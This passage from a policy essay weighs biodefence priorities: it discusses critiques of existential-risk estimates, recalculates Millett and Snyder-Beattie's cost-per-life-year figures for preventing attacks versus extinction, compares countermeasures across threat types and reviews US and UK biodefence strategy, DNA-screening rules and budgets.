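This leaves out economic losses and any benefit against natural disease, which could be large. But it suggests Leitenberg had a good case on deaths alone, unless officials expected an epidemic far worse than the experts' threshold of 100,000.

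Thorstad criticises the existential risk literature, not official assessments. He argues that most experts are deeply sceptical of Toby Ord's 1-in-30 estimate. Readers of the repost asked how he knew. One of them checked an earlier part of the series and found that the evidence was two papers, with seven authors between them, and a panel of four experts. Another, JWS, pointed out that during the 2022 tournament superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk fell while experts' estimates rose from 0.7% to 1%, and that Thorstad had cited only the fall.

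That is a fair criticism, and 1% is not very far from 1 in 30. But the tournament's panel of biorisk experts was small and probably more worried than most, and neither side has shown what most experts think.

Thorstad also cites studies that find little support for fears about do-it-yourself biology. Steven Byrnes replies that Ord's estimate covers the period to 2100, and that no present-day study can show what an amateur will be able to do in 2085. This is true, but it also means present-day evidence can hardly count against the estimate. Grilo adds that vaccines and protective equipment will improve over the same decades, so better technology doesn't necessarily increase risk.

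Leitenberg's complaint came up again in an exchange between Peeter Laas, a gene technologist who spent 13 years on an EU country's biological advisory board, and Jeff Kaufman, who takes catastrophic risk seriously. Laas wrote that the United States had spent $40–50 billion on anthrax research since 2001, and that spreading dangerous agents among laboratories was the main thing raising the risk. Kaufman largely agreed about the anthrax work. He said that the people he knew who worried about catastrophes didn't support it either, and that many past biosecurity measures had probably made the world less safe. A government can spend too much on anthrax and too little on contagious diseases, so critics of biodefence spending and people who fear catastrophes can want some of the same cuts.

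### What would $250 billion buy?

Millett and Snyder-Beattie compare small and large risks by asking what it costs to save a year of life. They consider a package that brings human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards, at about $250 billion for a century. The World Bank estimated that this would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that it would also prevent 20% of deaths from biological attacks, but only 1% of the extinction risk, because an attacker who wanted extinction would try to defeat medical defences. The cost per life-year is

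C / (N × L × R)

where C is the cost of the package, N is the number of attacks expected in a century, L is the number of life-years each one destroys and R is the share of the risk that the package removes. They count 50 life-years for each death. For one disaster a century that kills 10,000 people, the cost is

$250 billion / (1 × 500,000 × 0.2) = $2.5 million per life-year

For extinction, they also count everyone who would have lived later. They assume a constant population of 10 billion for 1.6 million years and round the total down to 10^16 life-years.

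| Risk | Expected number in a century | Cost per life-year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents that kill 1–10 people | 100 | $25–250 million |
| Events that kill 100–1,000 | 10 | $2.5–25 million |
| Disasters that kill 10,000–100,000 | 1 | $250,000–2.5 million |
| Extinction (power law estimates) | 0.00005–0.00014 | $18–50 |

They get an even lower cost, from 13 cents to $5, when they use extinction risk estimates from an informal conference survey. But the $5 figure is based on the participants' estimate for natural pandemics, not attacks.

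Preventing extinction comes out ahead by a factor of thousands, and nearly all of that advantage comes from counting people who don't exist yet. The next table shows the $18 figure recalculated under different assumptions about the future. The last column uses the corrected extinction risk of about 1 in 30 million a year, which is based only on fatal attacks.

| Whose lives count | Cost with the original risk | Cost with the corrected risk |
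| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone for 1.6 million years | $18 | $770 |
| Everyone, but with a 15% chance of extinction from other causes every century | $27,000 | $1.2 million |
| Only the 7 billion people alive in 2017 | $510,000 | $22 million |

If humanity has a long future, preventing extinction is very good value even if the estimated risk is 43 times too high. If only people alive today count, it costs about as much per life-year as preventing disasters, or far more if the risk is corrected. Millett and Snyder-Beattie ran a similar test by discounting future benefits and costs at 5% a year, which raised the power law figures to $190,000–500,000. They conclude that preventing the worst cases is still better value than preventing attacks with few casualties. That is right for incidents and events, but the range overlaps with the one for disasters.

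The middle row reflects a problem that Thorstad and others raised. At a 15% risk per century, humanity can expect to last only about seven more centuries, so preventing one cause of extinction saves much less than 1.6 million years. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, rejects the idea that extinction risk defeats the case for caring about the far future. One possible answer is that the risk may not stay high. Even a 1% chance of lasting 1.6 million years is worth 10^14 life-years, which would cut the $27,000 to about $1,800 or less.

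Whatever ethical view one takes, the rows show where the package does most good, not which policy to choose. Each row compares the full $250 billion cost with only some of the benefits, but a government that bought the package would get them all. The rows also omit natural pandemics. If one pandemic a century killed 50 million people, as the 1918 flu did, and the package prevented 20% of those deaths, it would cost $500 per life-year. That is an excellent price, and the estimate doesn't depend on any view about attackers or future generations.

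### Which measures work against several threats?

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues organise their recommendations under prevention, detection, attribution, readiness and response, and resilience. Measures that take effect after an outbreak has begun mostly work no matter who caused it, while prevention depends much more on the attacker.

| Measure | Lone actors and groups | States | Natural outbreaks and accidents |
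| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disease surveillance | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Broad vaccines, treatments and tests | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Attribution of attacks | Helps police, may deter | Helps to deter | Can help to rule out an attack |
| Laboratory safety and security | Helps against insiders | Little help | Helps against accidents |
| Screening of DNA orders | Helps | Little help if the state makes its own DNA | Little help |
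| Treaties and threats of retaliation | Little help | Helps | No help |

A government that is unsure who will attack should therefore lean towards the options at the top of the table. Millett and Snyder-Beattie similarly favour tests and treatments that work for many pathogens over those for a single disease.

Versatile measures can still leave gaps in defence against deliberate attacks. Mauroni quotes Junaid Nabi, a scientist who argues that American policy wrongly treats natural pandemics and deliberate attacks as one problem. Surveillance designed for natural variants may fail to recognise an engineered pathogen, and spending on stockpiles can leave less money for tracing attackers. Nabi wants to consolidate biodefence across agencies, while Mauroni wants specialised programmes with separate goals.

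A cheap measure against one threat can also be good value. In 2017 the Biological Weapons Convention had a support staff of three, who cost less than $1 million a year. The equivalent organisation for chemical weapons had a budget of $77 million and more than 450 posts. Lentzos wants governments to modernise the Convention, respond together to any violation and improve their ability to investigate alleged attacks. She also wants countries to open their biodefence work to review by others, so that it doesn't look like a weapons programme.

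Screening DNA orders mainly defends against people without a state's resources. A US policy issued on 5 November 2026 will require laboratories with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers that check both orders and customers. It takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the system workable but objects that it leaves out privately funded buyers, and asks Congress to cover every supplier. The objection is serious because a rule tied to research grants mostly covers people who already work under an institution's supervision.

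### How the US and UK divide their attention

Neither country's strategy prioritises one of small attacks, state programmes or catastrophes over the others. The White House's *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2022) covers natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks together. The Trump administration hasn't replaced it. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* calls for revising it and putting the national security adviser in charge.

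American priorities are clearer from the budgets than from the strategy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007* found that only 2% of federal biodefence money in those years went towards stopping countries and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons. Most of the rest presumably went on preparing for the consequences. Medical planning has since focused even less on particular attackers. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE) Multiyear Budget* (2026), a five-year plan from the US health department's preparedness office, says officials now look beyond the known terrorist threats.

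Other parts of the government work on single threats. The National Defense University's *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026) is about deterring the use of biological weapons. A separate policy treats some kinds of research as too risky to pursue, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reports that the White House had as many as 30 staff working on biological security by the end of Joe Biden's term, but at times had nobody working solely on it after Donald Trump returned to office. By August 2026, the administration was trying to strengthen its defences again. Federal spending in this area peaked in 2024 and then fell slightly.

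British policy also covers natural pandemics, accidents and biological weapons together, as the UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) show. Ministers write in the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) implementation report that biological risks regularly top the National Risk Register, citing COVID-19 as their example. Mauroni, usually a critic of such documents, praises the British strategy in *The UK Has a Solid Biological Security Strategy* for its clear language and achievable objectives. But according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control*, each biological risk has a lead department, which decides how much of its own budget to spend on that risk. A department can therefore rank its own risks without anyone having to compare a pandemic with an attack.
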